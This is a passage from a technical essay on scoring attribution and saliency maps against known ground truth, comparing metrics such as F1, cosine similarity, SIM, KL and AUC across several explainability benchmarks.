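| KernelSHAP | 1 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 1 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

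The coarse methods do badly because of false positives. RISE, KernelSHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM all have recall above 0.8, which is about the same as or better than that of integrated gradients, but their precision is 0.04 or less.

RISE seems to mark every pixel, in which case its precision equals the mask fraction q. Its precision rounds to 0.01 and its F1 to 0.03, so q is about 1.3% to 1.5%, or some 16 to 19 of the 1,296 pixels. Marking every pixel would then give an F1 of at least 0.025, which is better than the 0.02 that KernelSHAP and LIME score.

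These maps still have some value. RISE's relevance rank accuracy is 0.20, about fourteen times what a random ranking would achieve on masks this small. RISE also scores 0.94 on the insertion test, which restores pixels to an empty image, highest attribution first, and tracks how fast the class score recovers. Integrated gradients scores 0.92 and the best method scores 0.95. RISE may have an advantage in this test because it builds its maps by scoring partly hidden images.

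Brandt and colleagues noticed that the RISE maps look "offset/biased" but could not explain why. A likely cause is that RISE averages random masks that contain no negative values, so practically every pixel ends up above zero, whether or not it matters. Min-max normalisation would have removed most of that offset and probably changed RISE's place in the table.

### Two different references

F1 and cosine similarity use different references in this experiment. For precision, recall, F1 and IoU, Brandt and colleagues turned both the map and the ground truth into ones and zeros. For cosine similarity, they kept the graded contributions, which run from −1 to 1. The rule that the cosine equals √(precision × recall) therefore does not apply. If it did, the plain gradient would win on both scores, because its average precision and recall would give a cosine of about 0.59, against 0.41 for SmoothGrad.

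F1 and cosine can differ widely, as they do for the row of three pixels, whose contributions are ½, 0 and −½. The gradient equals the weights, 1, 0 and −1, but the plain gradient method takes absolute values, so its map is 1, 0, 1. The map marks exactly the two contributing pixels, so F1 is 1. The cosine between (1, 0, 1) and (½, 0, −½) is 0 because the products ½ and −½ cancel. If the method kept the signs, the cosine would be 1 and F1 would not change.

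SmoothGrad keeps the signs in this benchmark, which helps its cosine similarity. SquareGrad, which uses the same noisy gradients without signs, has a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for SmoothGrad. Signs probably also explain why RISE has a cosine of 0.00. A constant map would have a cosine of √q, or about 0.12, with a binary mask of this size, but 0 with contributions that cancel, as in the row above.

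### One value per pixel or three

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad also differ in format, with one value per pixel for the plain gradient and three for SmoothGrad. Brandt and colleagues made a version of the ground truth for each format. For the one-value version, they took the channel value furthest from zero at each pixel. Both versions have the same number of non-zero entries, but the three-value version has 3,888 entries instead of 1,296, so its mask fraction is a third as large, about 0.5%.

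Scoring the three channels separately can lower precision. If a map marks exactly the contributing pixels, but in all three channels, the three-value format gives two false positives for each true positive, so precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. Merging the channels raises both scores to 1. SmoothGrad has about four false positives for every true positive, and some of them could be the wrong channels of the right pixels. If most were, merging could raise its precision from 0.20 to 0.6 or more, and its F1 above the plain gradient's. Merging would change nothing if the false positives were all at separate background pixels. We can't tell from the published averages which case is closer to the truth.

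The extra zeros affect MAE even more. It rounds to 0.00 for all seven methods with three values per pixel, including integrated gradients, with a precision of 0.93, and VarGrad, with 0.20. It does not round to 0.00 for any of the other seven methods. Even a blank map with three values per pixel would round to 0.00, because at most 0.5% of the entries differ from zero, and none by more than 1. MAE does show RISE's offset, at 0.61, but it cannot rank the fine-grained methods.

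Comparing SmoothGrad with guided backpropagation is a fairer test of whether F1 and cosine conflict, because both methods give three signed values per pixel. Guided backpropagation has the higher F1 (0.64 against 0.31), but SmoothGrad has the higher cosine (0.77 against 0.69), so the conflict remains when the output format is the same.

Its main cause appears to be the strength of the false positives. Soft precision (S) and hard precision (P) together show how much stronger the average marked entry is inside the mask than outside:

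strength ratio = S / (1 − S) × (1 − P) / P

For SmoothGrad, this ratio is 0.53/0.47 × 0.80/0.20, or about 4.5. For guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, it is only 1.2. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over many images. SmoothGrad marks many irrelevant entries, but faintly, so they lower its hard precision much more than its cosine similarity. Its soft precision is 0.53, nearly the same as the plain gradient's 0.54.

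### What counted as marked

The cut-off therefore strongly affects F1, but Brandt and colleagues write only that the maps "were turned binary". The results suggest that any non-zero value counted. SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad have the same precision and recall to two decimals. Their maps should be non-zero in almost the same places, since all three start from the same kind of noisy gradients, but their values are quite different. Squaring a normalised value of 0.3 gives 0.09, so a cut-off such as 0.2 would mark many more entries for SmoothGrad than for SquareGrad. RISE's perfect recall is also consistent with counting every non-zero value.

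SmoothGrad has a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.31, but it scores 0.89 on relevance rank accuracy, which needs no cut-off value. The difference appears to come from the faint entries, which relevance rank accuracy doesn't count.

However, the rank scores in the table look too high. A map's top entries cannot include more of the mask than all its non-zero entries do, apart from zeros that land in the mask by chance. Relevance rank accuracy should therefore rarely exceed recall when every non-zero entry counts as a positive, yet the plain gradient has a rank accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.72. Either the two scores used different binary versions of the ground truth, or the software counted tied zeros as hits. SmoothGrad's gap is smaller, 0.89 against 0.85, but its true rank accuracy could be lower than either number. The strength ratio is better evidence that SmoothGrad's false positives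 are faint.

*The privacy-explainability trade-off*, a study of how privacy-preserving training affects attribution, keeps only positive values, blurs each map and computes precision at ten evenly spaced cut-offs instead of one. Using several cut-offs here would have shown whether SmoothGrad's precision recovers as soon as the cut-off rises above zero, as the strength ratio suggests.

### Averages of F1

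The F1 scores in the table can't be recomputed from its average precision and recall. For Grad-CAM, the harmonic mean of 0.04 and 0.82 is 0.08, but the F1 in the table is 0.03. Brandt and colleagues compute F1 for each map and then average the scores, which gives a different result from computing F1 from the averages.

The average F1 can equal the F1 of the average precision and recall but cannot exceed it, because the harmonic mean is a concave function of the two. RISE appears to be an exception, but only because its precision is rounded. The gap is small when a method behaves similarly on all images. The average F1 is 0.85 instead of 0.87 for integrated gradients, and 0.31 instead of 0.32 for SmoothGrad. The gap is large when errors vary between images. For example, if one map has a precision of 1 and a recall near 0, and another has the reverse, average precision and recall are both about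 0.5. The F1 of those averages is also about 0.5, but the average F1 is close to 0.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that both formulas are used under the same name for multi-class classifiers, and showed that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. Papers on attribution maps should state which formula they use.

The F1 of a single map is never below the smaller of its precision and recall. Grad-CAM, LIME and KernelSHAP each have an average F1 below their average precision, so each must have had lower recall than precision on some images, even though Grad-CAM's recall averages 0.82. The usual description of these methods, that they find everything but mark too much, is therefore not true of every image. Some of those maps may have been blank or nearly blank, in which case the results would also depend on how the software handles undefined scores.

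### Why integrated gradients comes first

Integrated gradients has the highest precision, F1 and cosine similarity, and gradient × input comes second on all three. They rank highest partly because, for a concept that counts in favour of a class, the ground truth defines a contribution as the weight times the pixel value. The gradient of a linear detector is its weight, so gradient × input computes almost the same formula. Integrated gradients with a black baseline does too wherever the network is linear.

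The plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributes. On the row of three pixels and the column of two, it marks the two pixels that contribute and the two black ones, so its precision there is 0.5. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value removes the black pixels and keeps the other two. The benchmark averages show a similar pattern, with a recall of 0.72 for both methods and a precision of 0.49 for the plain gradient and 0.85 for gradient × input.

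Whether those black pixels are errors depends on what the map is meant to show. If it should show what produced the score, they are errors, since a value of zero adds nothing. But brightening one would change the detector's output, so a developer who wants to know which pixels could alter the decision would want them on the map. Knowing every weight in the network does not settle which of these the map should show.

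Brandt and colleagues also point out that integrated gradients compares the image with darker versions of itself, which suits classes that require a concept to be present. It does not suit classes that require a concept to be absent, where the ground truth gives credit to dark pixels.

### Compactness and completeness

Brandt and colleagues propose two scores of their own in place of hard precision and recall. Both use the graded contributions and need no tuned cut-off. Let e be the map's value at a pixel and g the true contribution, both normalised to lie between −1 and 1. In the basic version, which ignores signs:

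- Completeness is 1 minus the average of | |e| − |g| | over the pixels that contribute. It plays the part of recall.
- Compactness is A / (A + B) and plays the part of precision. A adds up 1 − | |e| − |g| | over the contributing pixels that the map marks, and B adds up |e| over the marked pixels that do not contribute.

For example, a map might give 0.6 to a pixel with a true contribution of 0.8, and 0.1 to a background pixel. The contributing pixel adds 0.8 to A, and the background pixel adds 0.1 to B. Each faint false positive therefore has little effect, though thousands of them still add up. SmoothGrad has a compactness of 0.60, three times its hard precision, while the plain gradient has 0.54. SmoothGrad also has higher completeness, at 0.77 compared with 0.71. Both new scores therefore rank SmoothGrad above the plain gradient, as cosine similarity does.

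Signed versions of both scores measure positive and negative contributions separately, which shows imbalances that hard precision and recall hide by merging the two. SmoothGrad has a compactness of 0.70 and a completeness of 0.77 on positive pixels, but 0.47 and 0.75 on negative ones. It finds most of the pixels that count against the class, but also gives negative values to many that do not. Guided backpropagation has a similar imbalance, with 0.70 and 0.76 on positive pixels and 0.44 and 0.61 on negative ones. Its lower completeness on negative pixels may be another reason why it trails SmoothGrad on cosine similarity.

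The new scores also have a weakness in how they treat blank maps. A blank map automatically gets a compactness of 1. It also gets some completeness, because the penalty for missing a pixel with a contribution of 0.25 is only 0.25. Its "correctness", the average of the two, is therefore at least 0.5. Six of the fourteen methods score below 0.5: both versions of Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE, KernelSHAP and LIME.

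In the signed versions, the automatic 1 favors methods that never produce negative values. Grad-CAM's compactness on negative pixels is 1.00, although its completeness there is only 0.19. As a result, it scores higher than LIME on signed correctness, 0.46 to 0.41, despite scoring lower on unsigned correctness, 0.33 to 0.43. If compactness were 0 instead of 1 when a map misses every negative pixel, Grad-CAM's signed score would fall to about 0.21.

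Brandt and colleagues also compare measures by the gap between the best and worst methods, reasoning that a good measure should rate good and bad maps very differently. Unsigned compactness has a gap of 0.92, while deletion, a perturbation test that removes pixels instead of restoring them, has a gap of only 0.05. But hard precision has a gap of 0.91, and much of that comes from counting every non-zero value. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that a measure separates the methods correctly.

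### Vision transformers and absent patterns

Some failures in the 2023 benchmark are easier to see in the maps than in the scores. When a required concept also appears somewhere it does not count, Grad-CAM highlights every copy, because it works from the last convolutional layer and the network discards the irrelevant copies after that layer. These false positives are clearly errors of the map, since the network detects the extra copies but does not use them.

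Absent concepts are harder for the methods to show. Brandt and colleagues argue that for the class requiring exactly one of two concepts, the map should show both the concept that is present and the one that must be absent. Only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME do so, and only partly. When an image belongs to its class because a concept is absent from certain positions, none of the fourteen methods fully shows that absence. Many gradient methods pass nothing back through a unit that is switched off, so they cannot credit an absent concept. Someone who thinks absent concepts deserve no credit would draw a smaller mask, which would raise recall without changing the maps.

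Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) presented the successor benchmark, *BEAM*, at a pattern recognition conference in August 2026. It includes hand-built convolutional networks and adds hand-built vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others. *BEAM* confirms three of the earlier findings: fidelity differs between positive and negative pixels, methods highlight every copy of a concept when only some matter, and they fail to explain decisions that depend on an absent feature. It also finds that methods incorrectly explain non-linear relations between input and output.

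Including transformers matters because rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks may not hold for them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight trained networks and found that the rankings did not carry over reliably. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest against a box around the object, both on convolutional networks and on most transformers. When the maps were scored against pixel-level masks, most of that lead turned out to be saturation, meaning that the box test was too easy to tell accurate maps from inaccurate ones. On the hand-built network, where the mask is fewer than twenty pixels, the same two methods rank near the bottom. A coarse map can do well against a large box and badly against a tiny mask, so neither result alone is strong evidence of how good Grad-CAM is.

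### The origin of the pairing

Brandt and colleagues cite Riccardo Guidotti's *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (2021) for both cosine similarity and F1. Guidotti also avoided trained models. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026), his classifiers were systems of rules, so the importance of each input feature was known in advance. However, such classifiers can test only methods that need just inputs and outputs, such as LIME. The hand-built network doesn't have this limit because it has layers and gradients like any other network.

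*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) had already stressed how much the choice of similarity measure matters when researchers compare explanations with a known ground truth.

Guidotti's newer work with Miró-Nicolau and Spinnato returns to trained networks and gets its ground truth by intervention. They remove one part at a time, such as the beak or the wings, from images of computer-generated birds and record how much the model's output changes. They assign that change to every pixel of the part as its true importance. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered images are not unusual inputs for the network. This ground truth reflects what the model does, even where the model relies on the wrong feature. It is also graded, so F1 would need a cut-off for the ground truth as well as for the map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues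 use three measures from research on predicting where people look in a picture, rather than F1 or cosine similarity.

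## Gaze prediction and label tests: which errors each score notices

Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have much the same scoring problem as researchers who compare attribution maps with masks. An eye tracker records the points where people's eyes come to rest, a program outputs a map of predicted gaze, and a score compares the two. Both fields call their maps saliency maps, although a gaze map doesn't explain how a classifier works. The ground truth for gaze usually has continuous values, because researchers blur the recorded points into a smooth map.

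In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) examined eight scores for this task, using 300 photographs that 39 people had each viewed for two seconds. Of the five scores that matter most for attribution maps, three start by dividing each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. Below, P and Q are the predicted and true maps after this step.

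- Similarity (SIM) is Σ min(P, Q), the overlap between the two maps. It runs from 0 to 1.
- KL divergence is Σ Q × ln(Q / P). It is 0 for identical maps, and lower is better. A tiny constant keeps the formula from dividing by zero.
- Earth mover's distance treats P as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into Q. The cost is the amount moved times the distance, so lower is better.
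- Correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two maps, pixel by pixel.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random pixel from the true region has a higher value than a random pixel from elsewhere. Ties count as half.

### The small square again

The next table shows four of these scores for the 100 × 100 image with a 10 × 10 mask. KL uses Bylinskii and colleagues' constant, 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

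| Map | SIM | Correlation | KL | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ones | 0.01 | undefined | 4.6 | 0.50 |
| One correct pixel | 0.01 | 0.10 | 31 | 0.505 |
| 20 × 20 block holding the mask | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| Faint background: 1 inside, 0.1 outside | 0.09 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 1,000 pixels holding the mask | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| 100 pixels, 25 of them in the mask | 0.25 | 0.24 | 24 | 0.62 |

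For binary maps, SIM equals the lower of precision and recall. Each marked pixel holds an equal share of the map's total and each mask pixel an equal share of the mask's, so the overlap is TP divided by the larger of the two areas. F1 and cosine similarity are instead two different averages of precision and recall.

The 1,000-pixel map has nine false positives for every true positive, yet its AUC is 0.95. For a binary map,

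AUC = (1 + t − f) / 2

where t is the share of the mask that the map marks and f is the share of the background. The 900 false positives make up only 9% of the background, so they cost little. Mask size does not enter the formula at all. A map with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90 for any mask, although its F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.15 as the mask shrinks from half the image to 1%.

Faint false positives affect AUC even less. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so a background of 0.1 does not lower the score as long as every mask pixel has a higher value.

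KL penalizes omissions most. It weights each pixel by Q, which is zero outside the mask, so a false positive raises KL only by reducing the share of the map's total inside the mask. A map that covers the square and an equal area of background scores 0.69. Where the map is zero inside the mask, Q/P becomes very large, so a map that misses half the square scores about 15. The size of this penalty is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the constant. With a constant of 10⁻⁷, the single correct pixel would score 11 instead of 31.

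SIM also falls more when a map misses mask pixels than when it includes extra ones. Dropping 50 of the 100 mask pixels from a perfect map lowers SIM to 0.50. Adding 50 background pixels instead lowers it only to 0.67, because two-thirds of the map's total still lies in the mask.

Bylinskii and colleagues contrast this with correlation, which they describe as treating false positives and omissions alike. Swapping the map and the truth doesn't change the correlation, and a map half the size of the square scores 0.71 while one twice its size scores 0.70. But SIM is also unchanged by the swap and scores 0.50 for both maps, and correlation falls less for 50 extra pixels (to 0.81) than for 50 missing ones.

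SIM and correlation differ more clearly in how they handle the strength of false positives. Suppose a perfect map gains attribution outside the mask equal in total to that of 50 mask pixels. SIM is 0.67 however that attribution is spread. Correlation is 0.19 if it all sits on one pixel, 0.81 if it covers 50 pixels, and 1 if it covers the whole background evenly. Correlation works with squared values, so a few intense false positives lower it far more than many faint ones with the same total.

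### Deleting parts of a gaze map

To measure how omissions affect scores on real gaze data, Bylinskii and colleagues took the true map of each photograph and set randomly chosen pixels above the map's average value to zero. As simple baselines, they also scored a uniform map, a blob in the centre of the image, and one person's gaze as a prediction for everyone else.

| Map | Correlation | SIM | KL | AUC | Earth mover's distance |
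|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 25% deleted | 0.85 | 0.78 | 2.55 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 50% deleted | 0.70 | 0.59 | 5.64 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 75% deleted | 0.50 | 0.45 | 8.18 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| One person's gaze | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 | 0.80 | 3.48 |
| Centre blob | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 3.72 |
| Uniform | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 | 0.50 | 6.35 |

(AUC stops at 0.92 because people do not all look at the same points.)

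The correlations are close to what the binary formulas predict. For a binary map, deletion would leave precision at 1 and lower recall to 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The cosine would be the square root of recall, or 0.87, 0.71 and 0.50, and SIM would equal recall. The measured SIM values are higher than these recall values, partly because the test never deletes the fainter pixels.

Under KL, a true map with a quarter of its bright pixels missing scores worse than a uniform map, which contains no information about the photograph. Bylinskii and colleagues explain that KL treats a zero as a place where nobody could look, while most programs output zero for places where a look is only unlikely. Adding a small constant to every pixel can drastically improve a map's KL score. Attribution methods that set negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does, would have the same problem.

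The uniform map scores a SIM of 0.33 against gaze maps because they are broad and overlap with it a good deal. The all-ones map scores only 0.01 against the small square, which fills 1% of the image. A SIM of 0.4 is therefore poor for gaze prediction but good against a mask that small.

The choice of score also determines whether one person's gaze predicts other people's better than a blob in the centre does. The gaze map scores better on correlation, AUC and earth mover's distance, but the blob scores better on SIM and KL. One person looks at only a few points in two seconds, which leaves large gaps in the map. If the researchers had used only SIM and KL, they might have concluded that the content of a photograph matters less than its centre.

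For benchmarks that accept any kind of map, Bylinskii and colleagues recommend correlation or the closely related normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), which measures how far the values at the viewed points are above the map's average, in standard deviations. They prefer AUC or KL for tasks such as finding a target, where an omission is a serious error.

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, object to grading a single map on every score. They invented a gaze distribution, drew 1,000 sets of 100 viewed points from it, and worked out the best possible map for each score. All the maps came from the same known distribution, but they looked very different, and each came first on the score it was made for. The best map for correlation, for example, is about as blurred as the ground truth. Kümmerer and colleagues propose that a program predict probabilities and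 then convert them into a suitable map for each score.

That remedy is hard to apply to attribution, because attribution values are not probabilities that a pixel lies in the mask. But the objection still applies. If two attribution methods swap ranks under a different score, the cause may be the blur or scale of their maps rather than which pixels they highlight.

Still, the gaze scores often agree on which model is better. On the benchmark that Bylinskii and colleagues studied, the model rankings by correlation, NSS, AUC, SIM and earth mover's distance had pairwise rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.98. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.87 between five scores when ranking four models, where 1 means the same order. However, values from different scores are not comparable. For example, the maps of *TDSal* (2026), a model that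 predicts gaze during a task, have an AUC of 0.92, a correlation of 0.64 and a SIM of 0.50.

### Equal counts in different places

*Structure-measure* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) shows two maps of a handwritten digit, each with a square blacked out. The square lies inside the digit in one map and touches the edge in the other. Fan and colleagues consider the damage to the digit's shape clearly worse in one of them. But both maps have the same numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so no score based only on those counts can distinguish them.

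For binary maps, precision, recall, F1, cosine, MAE, correlation, SIM, KL and AUC all ignore how far false positives are from the mask. The 20 × 20 block around the small square has 300 false positives, all within a few pixels of the mask. Moving them to a far corner would not change any of these scores. For someone who wants to know what the network looked at, a generous margin around the right object is a minor fault, while a patch in the wrong corner could have a completely different cause.

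Earth mover's distance does separate the two cases. Turning the block into the square requires an average move of at most about 4 pixels. If the false positives lie 60 pixels away, the average move is about 45 pixels, because they hold three-quarters of the map's total.

However, earth mover's distance barely rose in the deletion test when half the bright pixels disappeared, because attribution from neighbouring pixels only had to move a short distance to fill the gaps. Bylinskii and colleagues also found that if people look at two separate places, the score can favour a map that marks the empty space between them. A map that highlights a cat's forehead could therefore score well even if the network used only the ears.

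### Adding and removing labels

The deletion test covers only omissions. Oikarinen and colleagues tested both kinds of error for text labels that describe what makes a neuron respond. A label predicts which inputs activate the neuron, just as a saliency map predicts which pixels belong to the mask, so precision and recall count inputs instead of pixels. The share of inputs that activate the neuron corresponds to the mask fraction q.

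Oikarinen and colleagues' missing-labels test takes a correct label and removes it from a random half of the inputs it applies to. Their extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until it applies to twice as many as before. A good score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match their label perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in each test.

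For a perfectly matched neuron, short formulas give the effect, where p is the number of labels removed or added as a share of the original number. The cosine formulas follow because cosine is √(precision × recall). The last two columns show how often each score decreased for real neurons.

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Fell, missing labels | Fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
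| Recall | 1 − p | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 1 / (1 + p) | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | (2 − 2p) / (2 − p) | 2 / (2 + p) | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 1 − p | 1 / (1 + p) | 94% | 100% |
| Cosine | √(1 − p) | 1 / √(1 + p) | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 1 − pq | 1 − pq | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − p/2 | 1 − pq / (2(1 − q)) | 99% | 54% |

Recall fails the extra-labels test because it stays at 1 no matter how many labels are added. Precision fails the missing-labels test because it doesn't reliably fall when labels are removed. On real neurons it fell 46% of the time, about what we would expect if removing labels at random raised precision as often as it lowered it.

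Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and neuron agree, changes by only pq. If a neuron responds to one input in a thousand, losing half the labels lowers its accuracy by 0.0005. For binary maps, accuracy is 1 minus MAE, so MAE also changes little when a map misses part of a small mask.

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, so it equals AUC when the label is binary. At q = 0.01, doubling the labels lowers it by only 0.005. F1 falls by a third in both tests, whatever q is.

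F1, IoU, cosine, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. The other verdicts were:

- Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC failed the extra-labels test.
- Precision and the difference in average activation between labelled and unlabelled inputs failed the missing-labels test. So did balanced accuracy and AUC with the roles of label and neuron swapped.
- Accuracy and Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, failed both.
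- Weighted pointwise mutual information and the swapped version of the precision-recall area were borderline.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested Pearson and Spearman correlation on a sample that was half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. Researchers use such samples to reduce the amount of labelling. Neither correlation passed, even though Pearson passes on a random sample. Adding so many active inputs raises q, as cropping an image around the object does, and makes false positives hard to find.

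These tests are easy to pass because a score needs to fall only slightly. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a label and checked whether the correct pairings ranked above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine 0.87, F1 and IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. They suspect that correlation and cosine, which use graded activations, did better because turning activations into ones and zeros discards information.

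### Cosine, correlation and a constant offset

Cosine similarity did well in both experiments, but adding a constant to the activations can ruin its result. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons trained to detect features of birds. Cosine similarity's result in the ranking experiment fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other score changed. The offset carries no information, because the next layer of the network could cancel it.

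Correlation is immune because it is the cosine of the two vectors after subtracting each one's mean:

correlation(a, g) = cosine(a − mean of a, g − mean of g)

For attribution maps, the difference between cosine similarity and correlation matters most when the map is nearly uniform. A map with 1 inside the small square and 0.9 everywhere else has a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the mask, about the same as the all-ones map. Its correlation with the mask is 1, and would still be 1 with a background of 0.999, because correlation measures only whether the map's differences from its average follow the mask, not how large they are.

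Correlation ignores a constant offset, which is useful when the offset is a by-product of the method, as it probably is for RISE. This is misleading when the values are shares of the model's output, because a map can correlate perfectly with the square even when nearly all of its attribution lies outside it. If a map is almost flat, tiny random fluctuations also determine its correlation but barely change its cosine similarity.

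### Bird silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues grade attribution maps with SIM, KL and AUC, following recommendations from a 2013 comparison of gaze scores by Nicolas Riche and colleagues. In one experiment, they turned the computer-generated birds into white silhouettes on black. Some classes became identical without colour, so the researchers kept 47 of the original 50. They again determined each part's true importance by removing one part at a time, so the ground truth has several levels. The next table gives the average scores of six methods.

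| Method | SIM | AUC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

(DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the pixels.)

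LIME comes last on SIM and first on AUC and KL. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that LIME and KernelSHAP work with superpixels, which separate the bird from the background well. These methods give the background little or no importance, which raises AUC, but they do not divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts.

LIME's numbers fit this account. Suppose a region is evenly important, and a map spreads its attribution evenly over a larger area that includes it. If that area is s times as large as the region, the map has a SIM of 1/s and a KL of ln s. At s = 3.4, these are 0.29 and 1.22, almost exactly LIME's averages. So LIME's maps may typically cover the important parts along with a good deal of the rest of the bird. Such maps could be enough to show whether the network used the bird at all, but not whether it used the beak.

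The AUC values near 0.5 for the gradient methods are harder to interpret. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute them to their version of AUC, AUC-Borji, which they say penalises maps that favour the centre of the image. But Bylinskii and colleagues note that two different scores go by that name. Riche and colleagues use it for shuffled AUC, which does penalise central maps because it takes its comparison pixels from places where people looked in other images. The centre blob scores only 0.51 on shuffled AUC. Ali Borji's own version doesn't penalise central maps because it takes its comparison pixels at random from the whole image, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe theirs as doing the same.

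LIME's lead on AUC could also come partly from the cut-offs, if Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used Borji's program. The program uses only the cut-offs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Gradient maps often have a few extreme pixels, and after normalisation almost all the others may fall below 0.1. The program then cannot separate those pixels, and AUC comes out near 0.5 even if their order is good.

The SIM averages need care as well. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation is 0.43 around a mean of 0.38. A score between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if some images score at least 0.86 and others below 0.09. Its tie for first place therefore mixes nearly perfect results with nearly worthless ones, while LIME's scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.16. (The spread of 1.21 listed for KernelSHAP is impossible for SIM and matches its KL entry, so it is probably a copying error.)

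In a second experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues traced each bird's outline and recorded its distance from the centre as a time series. With this data, RISE came first and LIME second on all three scores.

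## Synthetic cells and photo mosaics: cut-offs, mask size and negative values

The AUC score is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of the background that the map marks) as the cut-off changes. *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Tjoa and Guan, 2020) plots these curves for eight attribution methods on images of artificial cells. DeconvNet's curve looked the best, although its maps are full of grid-like false positives and its precision is low.

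The images fall into ten classes and have one of three kinds of background. Nine classes show a single cell, and the tenth shows none. Three of the nine are circular cells, one plain, one with a bar across it and one with a plus sign. Another three are rectangular cells that differ only in the colour of their border, and the last three are circles with one, three or eight tails.

Each pixel in the ground truth has one of three values. Pixels that distinguish a class, such as those in the bar or the coloured border, have the value 0.9. The rest of the cell has 0.4, because it shows where the cell is but not which kind it is, and the background has 0. Tjoa and Guan concede that there may be no single correct way to draw these regions.

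They fine-tuned three networks, ResNet34, AlexNet and VGG, which then classified 95% to 99% of the test images correctly. The eight methods are the plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, DeconvNet, guided Grad-CAM (guided backpropagation multiplied by Grad-CAM) and two approximations of Shapley values, GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP. The ninth method, mabCAM, is their own.

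### The five-band score

Tjoa and Guan turn a graded, signed map into hits and misses in four steps:

1. Add up the values of the three colour channels at each pixel.
2. Divide the map by its largest absolute value, so that it lies between −1 and 1.
3. Sort the pixels into bands with two cut-offs, at first 0.3 and 0.5. Values above 0.5 go into band 2, values from 0.3 to 0.5 into band 1 and values near zero into band 0. Negative values go into bands −1 and −2 in the same way.
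4. Compare each pixel's band with the ground truth, where the distinguishing feature is band 2, the rest of the cell band 1 and the background band 0.

| Ground truth | Map in band 0 | Map in the correct non-zero band | Map in any other band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | True negative | – | False positive |
| Cell body or feature | False negative | True positive | False positive |

Precision and recall then follow from the usual formulas, but they don't mean quite what they usually do. Suppose a cell has 100 pixels and the map leaves the background unmarked. The map puts 20 cell pixels in the correct band and 60 in a wrong one, and leaves 20 in band 0. Precision is 20/80 = 0.25, even though every marked pixel lies on the cell. Recall is 20/40 = 0.5, even though only a fifth of the cell is correct, because the 60 wrong pixels don't count as misses. If the 20 pixels in band 0 became strongly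 negative, recall would rise to 1.

The score also depends on the two cut-offs. Tjoa and Guan lower them together in steps of 0.005, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.025 and 0.225, and score every map at all 56 settings. The next table shows what happens to a few pixel values as the cut-offs fall.

| Map value | Pixel on the feature | Pixel on the cell body |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Hit throughout | False positive throughout |
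| 0.35 | False positive, then hit | Hit, then false positive |
| 0.2 | Miss, then false positive | Miss, then hit |
| 0.02 | Miss throughout | Miss throughout |

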